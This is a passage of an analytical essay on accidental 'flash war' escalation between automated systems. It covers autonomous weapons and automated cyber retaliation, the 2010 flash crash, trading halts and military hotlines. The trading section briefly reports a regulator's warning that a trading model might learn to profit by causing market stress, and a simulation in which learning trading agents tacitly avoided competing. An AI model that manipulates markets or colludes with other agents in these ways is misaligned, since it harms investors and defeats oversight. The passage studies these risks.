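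Armies on both sides of one war have had some autonomous weapons, which is the condition Altmann and Sauer set for their argument. No runaway exchange between the machines is publicly known. This is only slightly reassuring, because the two armies were already fighting as hard as they could, people still launch the drones, and a drone that hits a trench does not trigger an attack by another machine. A quiet border between two nuclear powers would be a much better test, but few if any autonomous systems have faced each other there yet.

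### Cyber operations, where replies are fast and attribution is slow

Automated attacks on computer networks ran at machine speed long before drones did. In January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. No administrator could respond in time, so defenders now let software automatically block suspicious traffic and disconnect infected machines. Automated defence is fairly safe when it only blocks attacks, but it becomes dangerous when it also strikes back.

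Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would detect incoming cyberattacks and could counterattack with no human involved. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries' computers. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the automated response might disable a Russian hospital. The agency has not confirmed that it ever used MonsterMind, and no exchange of attacks involving it has been recorded, so the case is evidence only of an idea and perhaps a project.

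Identifying the real attacker, known as attribution, still takes people a long time. They compare the code with earlier attacks, trace who rented the servers and check secret intelligence. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures after 25 days. Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia for the attack that disabled the Viasat satellite network as the 2022 invasion began, and nearly eight months for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, though they probably knew sooner in private. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that resembled North Korea's, but the US and British governments later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A defence that retaliated within a second would have had only the planted code as evidence.

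#### Have states answered cyberattacks with force?

Cyber operations have very rarely escalated. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Of 126 pairs of rivals, only 20 had used cyber operations against each other, in 111 incidents, most of them minor. The NotPetya attack caused perhaps $10 billion of damage, and governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges.

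In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyber operations rarely escalate. A serious operation needs secret access to the target, which can take months to obtain and which one software update may remove. A government that wants to retaliate may therefore have no suitable operation ready. The effects are often limited, temporary and hard to predict, so they seldom force a rival to respond with bombs. Because much of the activity is secret, both sides can also pretend that little has happened.

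A cyberattack can replace force. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, and President Trump called off an air strike at the last minute, saying it would have killed about 150 people over an unmanned aircraft. US Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The clearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, shortly after stopping an attempted cyberattack. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking probably influenced the choice of target more than the decision to fight.

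These incidents can't show how an automated defence would behave, because people chose the response in nearly all of them. The survey experiments on cyber retaliation have the same limit. In the incidents, slow attribution gave tempers time to cool and officials time to find a mild reply. A program that hacks back would remove much of what has kept cyber conflict limited. It would still face the Lonergans' other obstacle, because it can't use access it doesn't have, but it might cause trouble with simple attacks on whatever machine appeared to be the source.

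#### Does the rise in AI-assisted attacks change this?

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

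On that description, the rise weakens some of the Lonergans' reasons more than others. Agents that find flaws quickly and cheaply could give a government more ways to retaliate on short notice. They don't obviously make the effects of an attack more serious, and a government would respond with bombs only if the effects were serious. More attacks also mean more chances for a government to mistake a criminal gang for a hostile state. AI agents have also got into companies' networks without anyone intending an attack, and a victim may not be able to tell such an intrusion from a deliberate one.

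Schuler reports a related case involving preparation for physical attacks, in which Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who used Claude to track US naval forces from public data and assemble material for targeting them. The user also asked Claude to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems. A navy that found someone probing its terminals might see ordinary spying in peacetime but the first stage of a missile attack in a war, when it would have less time to decide which it was.

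None of this has yet led to a documented armed response to an AI-assisted cyberattack. A few months of data can't overturn a record of about 25 years, but during that period attacks were slower and people usually decided how to respond. The record will be a less useful guide if governments automate their responses, though its usefulness will probably fall much less if they automate only their defences.

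### Has any pair of automated systems escalated?

There appears to be no public record of two rival militaries' automated systems escalating a conflict with each other. Machines on opposing sides do fight, as when a ship's automatic gun destroys an incoming guided missile, but that encounter ends there because destroying the missile doesn't cause another launcher to fire.

The closest military case to a flash war involved two machines on the same side. Within days of the Tornado's loss in 2003, a Patriot radar in Iraq locked onto an American F-16. The aircraft's warning receiver alerted the pilot that a radar was targeting him, and he fired a missile that hit the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt. One machine's error had set off another's alarm, and the pilot fired before anyone worked out that both machines belonged to the United States. A human decided to fire, and the exchange stopped after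 one shot, but the incident shows how an exchange could start between rivals who couldn't simply radio each other.

The lack of a worse case is weak evidence, partly, and most obviously, because of secrecy. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s. The Chinese ship's story took months to emerge and depends on anonymous sources, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* notes that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using that model. If two countries' systems clashed briefly at sea or inside a network, each government would have only its own records, and both would have good reasons to call the clash a malfunction or say nothing.

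Survivorship bias also distorts the record. A near miss is recognized because somebody caught the error. If the chatbot had misidentified a warehouse and an air strike had destroyed it, the file might still list a successful attack on a weapons store. If a false alarm had started a full nuclear war, few people would be left to record it.

Secrecy can hide a small clash but hardly a large war. Survivorship matters most for the very largest wars, since a limited fight between drone swarms would leave plenty of witnesses. One can therefore be confident that no medium-sized flash war has happened unnoticed. Small ones are harder to exclude, and any living observer would find that no civilisation-ending one had occurred, however high the risk had been.

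Even without these distortions, a record with no accidental wars can't rule out a small chance of war per incident. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the US warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. None led to war. If the alarms were independent and each had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all 147 without one would have been 0.98^147, or about 5 percent. The record from those 18 months is therefore strong evidence against any rate above 2 percent, but 147 alarms are too few to distinguish a 1 percent rate from zero.

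The sample of tense encounters between automated forces is far smaller, and nobody outside the militaries knows its size. If there have been only ten, and all ended peacefully, the risk in each could be anywhere from zero to about 26 percent by the same 5 percent standard. Stock exchanges have a much longer record of automated systems reacting to each other, and regulators can read both sides' orders afterwards.

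## What flash crashes and trading halts show

The best-documented case of automated trading systems making each other's reactions worse is the fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash. Their final findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. Their account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

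At 2.32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon wanted to sell too, and often sold to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their holdings grew by only about 200.

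The fund's program based its sales on trading volume, and all this activity counted toward that volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, it would try to sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning, and the fund still had about 40,000 to sell. Terrence Duffy, head of the company that runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that in the last moments the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in roughly half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010).

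The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, under a rule that applied when a chain of stop orders threatened to move the price by more than six points. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the system did not match buyers with sellers. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

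Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise. By 3.08 p.m. the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level. The fund's program kept selling until about 2.51, well into the recovery, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had turned. With most real buyers gone, some orders were filled against "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2.40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which was harsh on investors whose losses fell just short of the cut-off. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who sold for $18 did not.

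### Did fast traders cause the fall?

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* says the official investigation found that high-frequency algorithms were the primary drivers of the crash. This overstates the joint report, which says that the crash began with the fund's sale and that fast traders first absorbed some of it, then added to the pressure.

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May 2010 and the three days before. It classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounted for 34 percent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders, who together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, could not have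 absorbed a sale of that size and did not try to.

The main finding is that these traders behaved much as usual during the crash. On ordinary days, they tended to sell just before a price fell. They made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a buyer's standing offer, but 55 percent immediately before a drop. The statistical link between their holdings and price changes did not change significantly as prices collapsed on 6 May. It did change for slower intermediaries, some of which stopped trading.

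The fast traders seem not to have started the crash but probably made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while buyers were scarce, and prices fell further. But Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim to have measured cause and effect, and they had data only on completed trades. A firm that cancelled its offers to buy would have deepened the crash without appearing in the data. The fall also lasted only about 800 seconds, which makes a change in behaviour harder to detect.

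In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

The crash is relevant to flash war because it can be explained without a malfunction. Programs that had worked well for months responded normally to an unusually large sale, and their responses made things worse, much as in Scharre's story.

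### How trading halts work

U.S. regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger it because the Dow fell less than the required 10 percent. In response, regulators tightened the market-wide rule and added halts for single stocks. The table compares these rules with the futures pause and with a market-wide breaker that China tried in 2016.

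| Rule | Measure | Trigger | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause, 2010 | Futures price | Stop orders would move it more than 6 points | 5 seconds |
| US single-stock halt | Share price against its average over the past five minutes | Usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others | 5 minutes or more |
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes for each of the first two; the rest of the day for the third |
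| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index against the previous day's close | Moves of 5% and 7% | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day |

The single-stock rule, called the LULD Plan (for "limit up, limit down"), keeps trades in each share within a price band. For example, a large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers lower their best offer to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". If the offers at that price are not all bought or cancelled within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes. The band moves with the average price and is twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

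A halt can help by interrupting programs that are reacting to each other and by giving potential buyers time to notice that something is cheap. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credited its five-second pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the recovery. The company was praising its own rule, but the timing suggests that the pause helped.

A market can also recover without a trading halt. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kirilenko and colleagues compare the 2010 crash with 15 October 2014, when the price of US government bonds rose sharply for no obvious reason. The price came back down within about 12 minutes, without a market-wide halt.

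### When halts made things worse

The new single-stock rule had its hardest early test on Monday, 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. These products were halted more than three times each on average, so for many of them the price had not settled after one pause.

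Part of the trouble was that funds could start trading before the shares they held. The New York Stock Exchange opened many of its stocks late, in part because it used a partly manual process on volatile days. By 9.35, five minutes after the opening, it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. Traders therefore had to guess what many funds were worth. One financial adviser had set stop orders to limit his clients' losses to 15 percent, but prices fell so fast that the orders went through at losses of 30 percent.

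The late opening also kept the market-wide breaker from triggering. According to SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the main fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7.8 percent at its lowest. The official index fell only 5.2 percent because it used Friday's closing prices for New York stocks that hadn't opened yet. The breaker required a 7 percent fall in the index, so trading continued.

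Halts then slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the exchange where many of the funds traded allowed only a narrow range of prices after a halt, which limited how quickly a fund could rebound and may have caused further delays.

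The exchanges also lacked common rules for reopening. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, by ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, argued that the halts had moderated the market's response overall but that the lack of common rules may have added to the disruption. Almost a year and a half later, the SEC approved a fix that extended each pause until the stock's main exchange had reopened trading (Federal Register, 2017).

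It is unclear how much of the damage the halts themselves caused. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the pauses to a jump in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers willing to post prices. A study by the consultancy Cornerstone Research for the SEC (2017) found that funds with more pauses also had wider gaps between buying and selling prices. But a fund in serious trouble would have had both even if the pauses did not make it worse.

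China's circuit breaker failed more clearly. On 4 January 2016, the first day the breaker was in use, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January before 10 a.m., after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

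The thresholds were too close together. An investor who returned from the first pause knew that another 2 percent fall would halt trading until the next day, so it made sense to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam theorized in 1994 that traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which can make the halt more likely.

Evidence on whether price limits and trading halts draw prices towards them is mixed. In 2003, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper price limit, but they found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. In March 2020, the US market-wide breaker halted trading on four days, and the index didn't reach the 13 percent threshold on any of them. An industry working group concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The first two US thresholds were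 six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, though the two countries' markets also differed in many other ways.

A magnet effect would be more dangerous between militaries. If commanders knew that a certain level of violence would freeze all their weapons, whoever expected to be worse off after the freeze would have a reason to fire first.

### Trading by newer AI systems

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules. Newer systems can learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on similar models and all sell at once. It also said that a model might learn that market stress increases its profits and then act to cause that stress.

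Experiments in 2025 gave some support to both sides. Dou, Goldstein and Ji let trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs came to avoid competing hard with each other, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. At the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee repeated earlier laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of the human participants. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But instructions that explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit could induce them to herd.

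The second result is somewhat reassuring, because herding deepens crashes. But a thousand traders who consult the same model may all reach the same wrong answer without copying one another, and so might drones with identical software. The sensitivity to instructions also resembles what researchers found when language models controlled countries in wargames. Neither experiment included trading halts, so they don't show whether halts would still work.

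### What a recovery needs and a war lacks

The futures market recovered under favourable conditions. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Everyone could see the same price, and regulators and exchanges could undo the worst of the damage in the linked share markets. Two rival militaries would have almost none of these advantages.

A trading pause works better when there is only one venue. When the futures exchange paused the E-mini that same afternoon, nobody could trade it anywhere else. Shares, however, trade on many competing venues. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture 18 seconds later, but both kept falling as orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. The regulators concluded that this did not cause the wider crisis. War has even more venues, so if two drone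 swarms stopped firing at each other in a strait, the fight could continue in computer networks or in space, and the side losing at sea might want to continue it there.

Price is an unusually good trigger for a trading halt because it is a single public number that comes from trades both parties accepted. Even so, an out-of-date index disabled the circuit breaker in August 2015. In a war, each side measures an attack with its own sensors and hides its losses, and the two may not agree that a shot was fired. For example, sunlight on the water would register as an attack on only one side's instruments. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that a military circuit breaker could measure the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, but these numbers might barely change in the first minute of a clash between swarms.

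The lack of a central authority is probably the most serious problem. An exchange runs the computer that matches orders, so it can stop trading without the traders' consent. A trader also loses little by being stopped, since everyone else has stopped too. Nobody controls the weapons on both sides of a war. A swarm that pauses alone may be destroyed, so its commander would need to be sure the enemy's swarm was pausing at the same moment.

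A five-second trading pause was enough in 2010 because computers could place new orders in that time. Commanders need minutes to think, so a pause for them would have to last far longer, and each side would be exposed to cheating throughout.

Losses in a market are also easier to reverse. An exchange can cancel a trade because both parties and the property still exist. A government can pay for a destroyed drone or compensate the families of a ship's crew, but it can't bring the crew back. Once people have died, a government's own public may not let it treat the clash as an error.

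Markets also differ from wars in a way that halts can't change. A falling price attracts buyers, because shares that were worth $40 in the morning look cheap at $30, but weakness in a war may attract another attack. In the simple model of escalation, a market's *k* tends to fall once prices have dropped far enough, whereas a commander who is losing may raise it. The bond market could therefore recover by itself in 2014, but there is little reason to expect two swarms to stop escalating by themselves.

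The 2010 crash is fairly good evidence that automated systems can cause a sudden collapse even when each one is working normally. But militaries interact far less often than traders do, so the crash is a poor guide to how often this would happen between them. The market's quick recovery is also no reason to expect a flash war to be brief or mild.

### Why a crash is a poor model of the flash economy

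The financial crash of 6 May 2010 is not necessarily a better guide to an automated economy than to a war, although the crash and such an economy both involve programs that trade. Most participants in the crash could see that something had broken and wanted it to stop. In an automated economy, most people would welcome the growth that drift brings, so they would not want a halt.

After August 2015, investors complained about trading halts that had held back rising prices, even though the halts lasted only minutes and applied to everyone. A regulator who paused a boom for months, because of harm that had not yet appeared, would presumably face much stronger opposition.

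A breaker also detects sudden moves but misses steady ones. The US market-wide rule compares the index only with the previous day's close, so the index could fall 5 percent a day for ten trading days, losing about 40 percent, without triggering a halt. Drift could go undetected in the same way, through a long series of changes that each look acceptable compared with the one before.

A fixed starting point would solve that problem, but it would still be unclear what to measure. In Critch's Production Web, the statistics would show cheaper housing and rising output, which would look like good news. Market prices might not reflect the later environmental harm until people already depended on the firms causing it.

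Recovery from a flash economy would also be different. In 2010 the market had an earlier price to return to, and it recovered most of the way in 36 minutes. After a year of drift, people would be relying on automated firms for their houses and food, so cancelling the firms' deals would hurt people at once.

An economy of automated agents could still have crashes of its own. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional one in July 2028, when a minor bug sends companies' agents rushing to other cloud providers. The providers' agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, power utilities impose blackouts, self-driving cars block the streets, and investors' trading agents throw the stock market into chaos until the authorities shut all markets. This flash crash extends beyond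 finance, and everyone involved wants it to end.

Protection against that kind of breakdown might do little about drift. It could even speed drift up, because people would have more reason to trust automated firms that never seemed to fail.

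## Hotlines and confidence-building measures between militaries

No authority can halt two rival militaries the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so they have to rely on talking to each other and on rules agreed beforehand. Rules of conduct and advance notice of missile tests make alarming events rarer and easier to explain. Once something has gone wrong, leaders can use a hotline to ask about it if they still have time, and later to help end the fighting if they want to stop. In fighting that lasts seconds, only limits already built into the weapons can have any effect.

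A hotline is most useful early in a crisis. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that retaliation in an AI-powered military crisis brings more AI-enabled weapons into action, each of which could also fail. A call that clears up the first incident before either side retaliates removes those additional risks.

### The Cuban crisis and the 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US and Soviet leaders had no fast way to reach each other. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. The US embassy in Moscow had to translate and encode it, and the full text reached Washington nearly 12 hours after the embassy received it. A second, tougher message arrived the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first, and his advisers argued over which one to believe. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly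 Dobrynin, later recalled handing his urgent cables to a Western Union bicycle messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop on the way. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the news read out on Radio Moscow because a broadcast was quicker than a letter.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963. As Horowitz and Scharre explain in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), both sides accepted that war might come but wanted to ensure it did not start by accident or misunderstanding.

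The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Text is slower than speech, but it avoids mishearing and gives a leader time to think. Operators have tested the line every hour since it opened, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. The two sides also had a radio link as a backup in case the cable was damaged, as it was once when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it.

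The best evidence that the hotline worked comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said they had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship while a Soviet fleet was nearby. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why.

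Nobody knows whether the Soviet fleet would otherwise have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt, but a hotline can remove that kind of doubt about a flight's purpose. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Leaders can use a hotline to make threats as well as to reassure, and a clear threat may be safer than one the other side has to guess at.

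### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two different Soviet warships in two days.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give notice of exercises that might endanger passing ships. Naval attachés handled complaints, and the two navies met every year to review them. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail, which made it easier to accept.

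According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in the early 1970s, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the agreement. In the 1980s, Soviet warships sometimes deliberately pushed against American ships. In the best-known case, two Soviet vessels bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters off Crimea in 1988.

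That case shows the limit of such rules, which help captains who want to avoid a collision but do little to stop a captain ordered to cause one. The 2024 CNAS report makes the same point about a Russian aircraft that harassed and then hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023.

Agreements of this kind can still make a deliberate clash less deadly. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons and troops along their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in 2020, they mostly used fists and clubs, and the 2021 CNAS report concludes that this probably kept the death toll down, though at least 24 soldiers died. In the simple model of escalation, the agreement failed to prevent the first blow but kept *k* low. It has weakened since, and the 2024 report says both sides now regularly violate it.

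### The notification centres of 1987

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres send routine notices, such as advance warning of a ballistic missile test, while leaders use the hotline for urgent messages. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a State Department official runs the American centre and the deputy is a serving senior officer, traditionally from the Air Force.

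The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023 under New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty but said it would still announce missile launches. Russia's decision to keep the launch notices while dropping almost everything else is good evidence that both governments found them useful, though it doesn't show that any particular notice prevented a war.

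Notice of a launch also has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crews never got the message, and they saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch, and several minutes passed before Russian officers could tell that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

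Automated warning software would need notices of test launches in its data, which is easy to arrange in principle. But if a notice makes the software less likely to treat a launch as an attack, a rival could announce a test and attack under that cover. Militaries would probably let a notice prompt a human check but not cancel an alarm.

### When nobody answers

The American hotline with Beijing has a much worse record than the one with Moscow. Washington and Beijing agreed on a presidential hotline in the late 1990s. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton called to apologise, but no one picked up, according to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*.

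On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The plane had to land on Hainan Island, where China detained the crew. Accounts differ on how long China then left American calls unanswered. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, says 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that it was more than 12 hours before she found her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina and had the hosts take a phone to him.

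The United States and China added a line between their defence ministries in 2008. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser recalls in The Standard's *It just rang*, and officials did not speak until about 24 hours later. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called within hours, but his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, declined to take the call, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk.

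The line has worked at least once. In autumn 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes this success as an exception, since China usually suspends contact in a crisis.

This record has several possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The 2024 CNAS report suggests that Beijing treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour. If so, contact will be unavailable whenever relations are bad. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, blames hierarchy. In remarks quoted by AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until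 top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Better hotline equipment would not solve either problem, but authorising duty officers in advance to pass on simple facts might help with the second.

Other countries besides China have left hotlines unused. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan complained that India had not used their military hotline to warn it, and India admitted the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not fire back. It is hard to say what an automated defence with a standing order would have done. Even if a country does call after such an accident, it may not yet understand what happened well enough to explain it.

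### How long a call takes

Even a line that both sides answer is slow compared with the machines.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Each reply in the earlier model of a swarm clash | 5 or 10 seconds |
| A person thinking through an alert | A few minutes |
| Flight of India's stray missile in 2022 | About 7 minutes |
| Flight of a long-range ballistic missile | Up to 30 minutes |
| A short message on the Washington–Moscow hotline | Minutes, plus translation and the time to write a reply |
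| Full text of Khrushchev's letter reaching Washington in 1962 | Nearly 12 hours |
| Chinese silence in 2001 | More than 12 hours |
| Notice needed to set up a call on the US–China defence line | 48 hours |

Elmgren and Koh point out that the 48-hour rule makes the defence line nearly useless in emergencies unless the other side waives the rule. Even if two defence ministers could be talking within 15 minutes, their swarms, replying to each other every ten seconds, would have had time for 90 replies by then, and both swarms would have run out of drones long before that. The call might still stop the next clash, or keep this one from spreading to ships with crews.

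How much a hotline helps therefore depends on the kind of flash war. In Critch's Flash War v.1a, the false alarm triggers total retaliation at once and there is nobody to call. In v.1b, a team of people receives the false alarm, and a call could save everyone if the team is allowed to wait for the answer. The public order to retaliate probably forbids waiting. The other government would also deny attacking whether or not it had, so it would need to offer something the team can check, such as by pointing to a particular radar track.

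The fictional crisis in *The Machine Beneath* leaves more time, with 33 minutes between the first American alert and China's decision to strike. A staffed text line like the Moscow hotline could carry a message or two in that time, enough to explain that the satellites were moving because of a collision with a fishing boat. The real case of the Chinese cargo ship in 2026 probably allowed hours, so American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo, though they might not have believed the answer.

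A hotline could do the most good in dealing with red lines in drone fleets. Two governments could use it to ask each other what would count as crossing a line, and to agree to loosen their rules on the same day so that neither has to go first. Horowitz and Scharre note that private talks may reduce the pressure to save face or look strong. That pressure traps the leaders in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Voters would eventually find out about a concession, but a leader could defend it more easily by showing that the other side had made a matching one.

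A hotline helped during a battle in eastern Syria in February 2018, when American aircraft and artillery fought for several hours against a force that included Russian mercenaries. American and Russian officers already had a line for avoiding accidents there, and they used it before, during and after the fight. The Russian side said it had no troops in the attacking force, which let both governments treat the battle as something less than a clash between Russia and the United States. People made the decisions on both sides, and the officers on the line had the authority to speak.

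Ending a war is also difficult because a cease-fire works only if the order reaches the weapons, and militaries often want autonomy so that drones can keep fighting when an enemy has jammed their links. The 2021 CNAS report compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Belgium. It would help if each drone stopped attacking after, say, an hour without contact, but an enemy who knew about the timer would have another reason to jam the links.

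### Measures proposed for military AI

Horowitz and Scharre offer their measures as ideas for further study and don't endorse any particular one. Some are general, such as talks between academics, talks between militaries and a code of conduct. The more specific ones deal with testing and with machines that meet in contested areas. The measure most like the 1972 naval agreement is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, which would set rules for how the machines behave near each other.

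Such an agreement would need more detail than the naval one. A human captain can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as Horowitz and Scharre put it, whereas a drone can only follow its programmed rules, even when they no longer make sense. The rival also can't tell whether a drone fired on someone's order, by mistake, or under a rule that was written months ago and worked as intended.

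However, a rule of this kind is the only diplomatic tool that can work at machine speed, because governments agree on it in advance. For instance, two navies could agree that a drone acting without human approval may shoot down an incoming missile but may not attack whatever launched it. If both sides followed the rule, the sun glint in the strait would cause one swarm to fire at a missile that wasn't there, but neither swarm would attack the other without human approval.

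The 2024 CNAS report focuses on uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the Indo-Pacific and on measures that could take effect within five to fifteen years. It expects autonomous weapons to arrive at sea and in the air regardless of diplomacy, so it proposes rules for using them safely rather than bans. It would first extend existing agreements between the United States and China on encounters between ships and aircraft. It also proposes standard signals, including one to show that an operator has lost control of a drone. Ships already use a similar signal, two red lights one above the other, to show that they can't manoeuvre as they should.

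The two reports' main measures differ a good deal in how easily a rival could check them:

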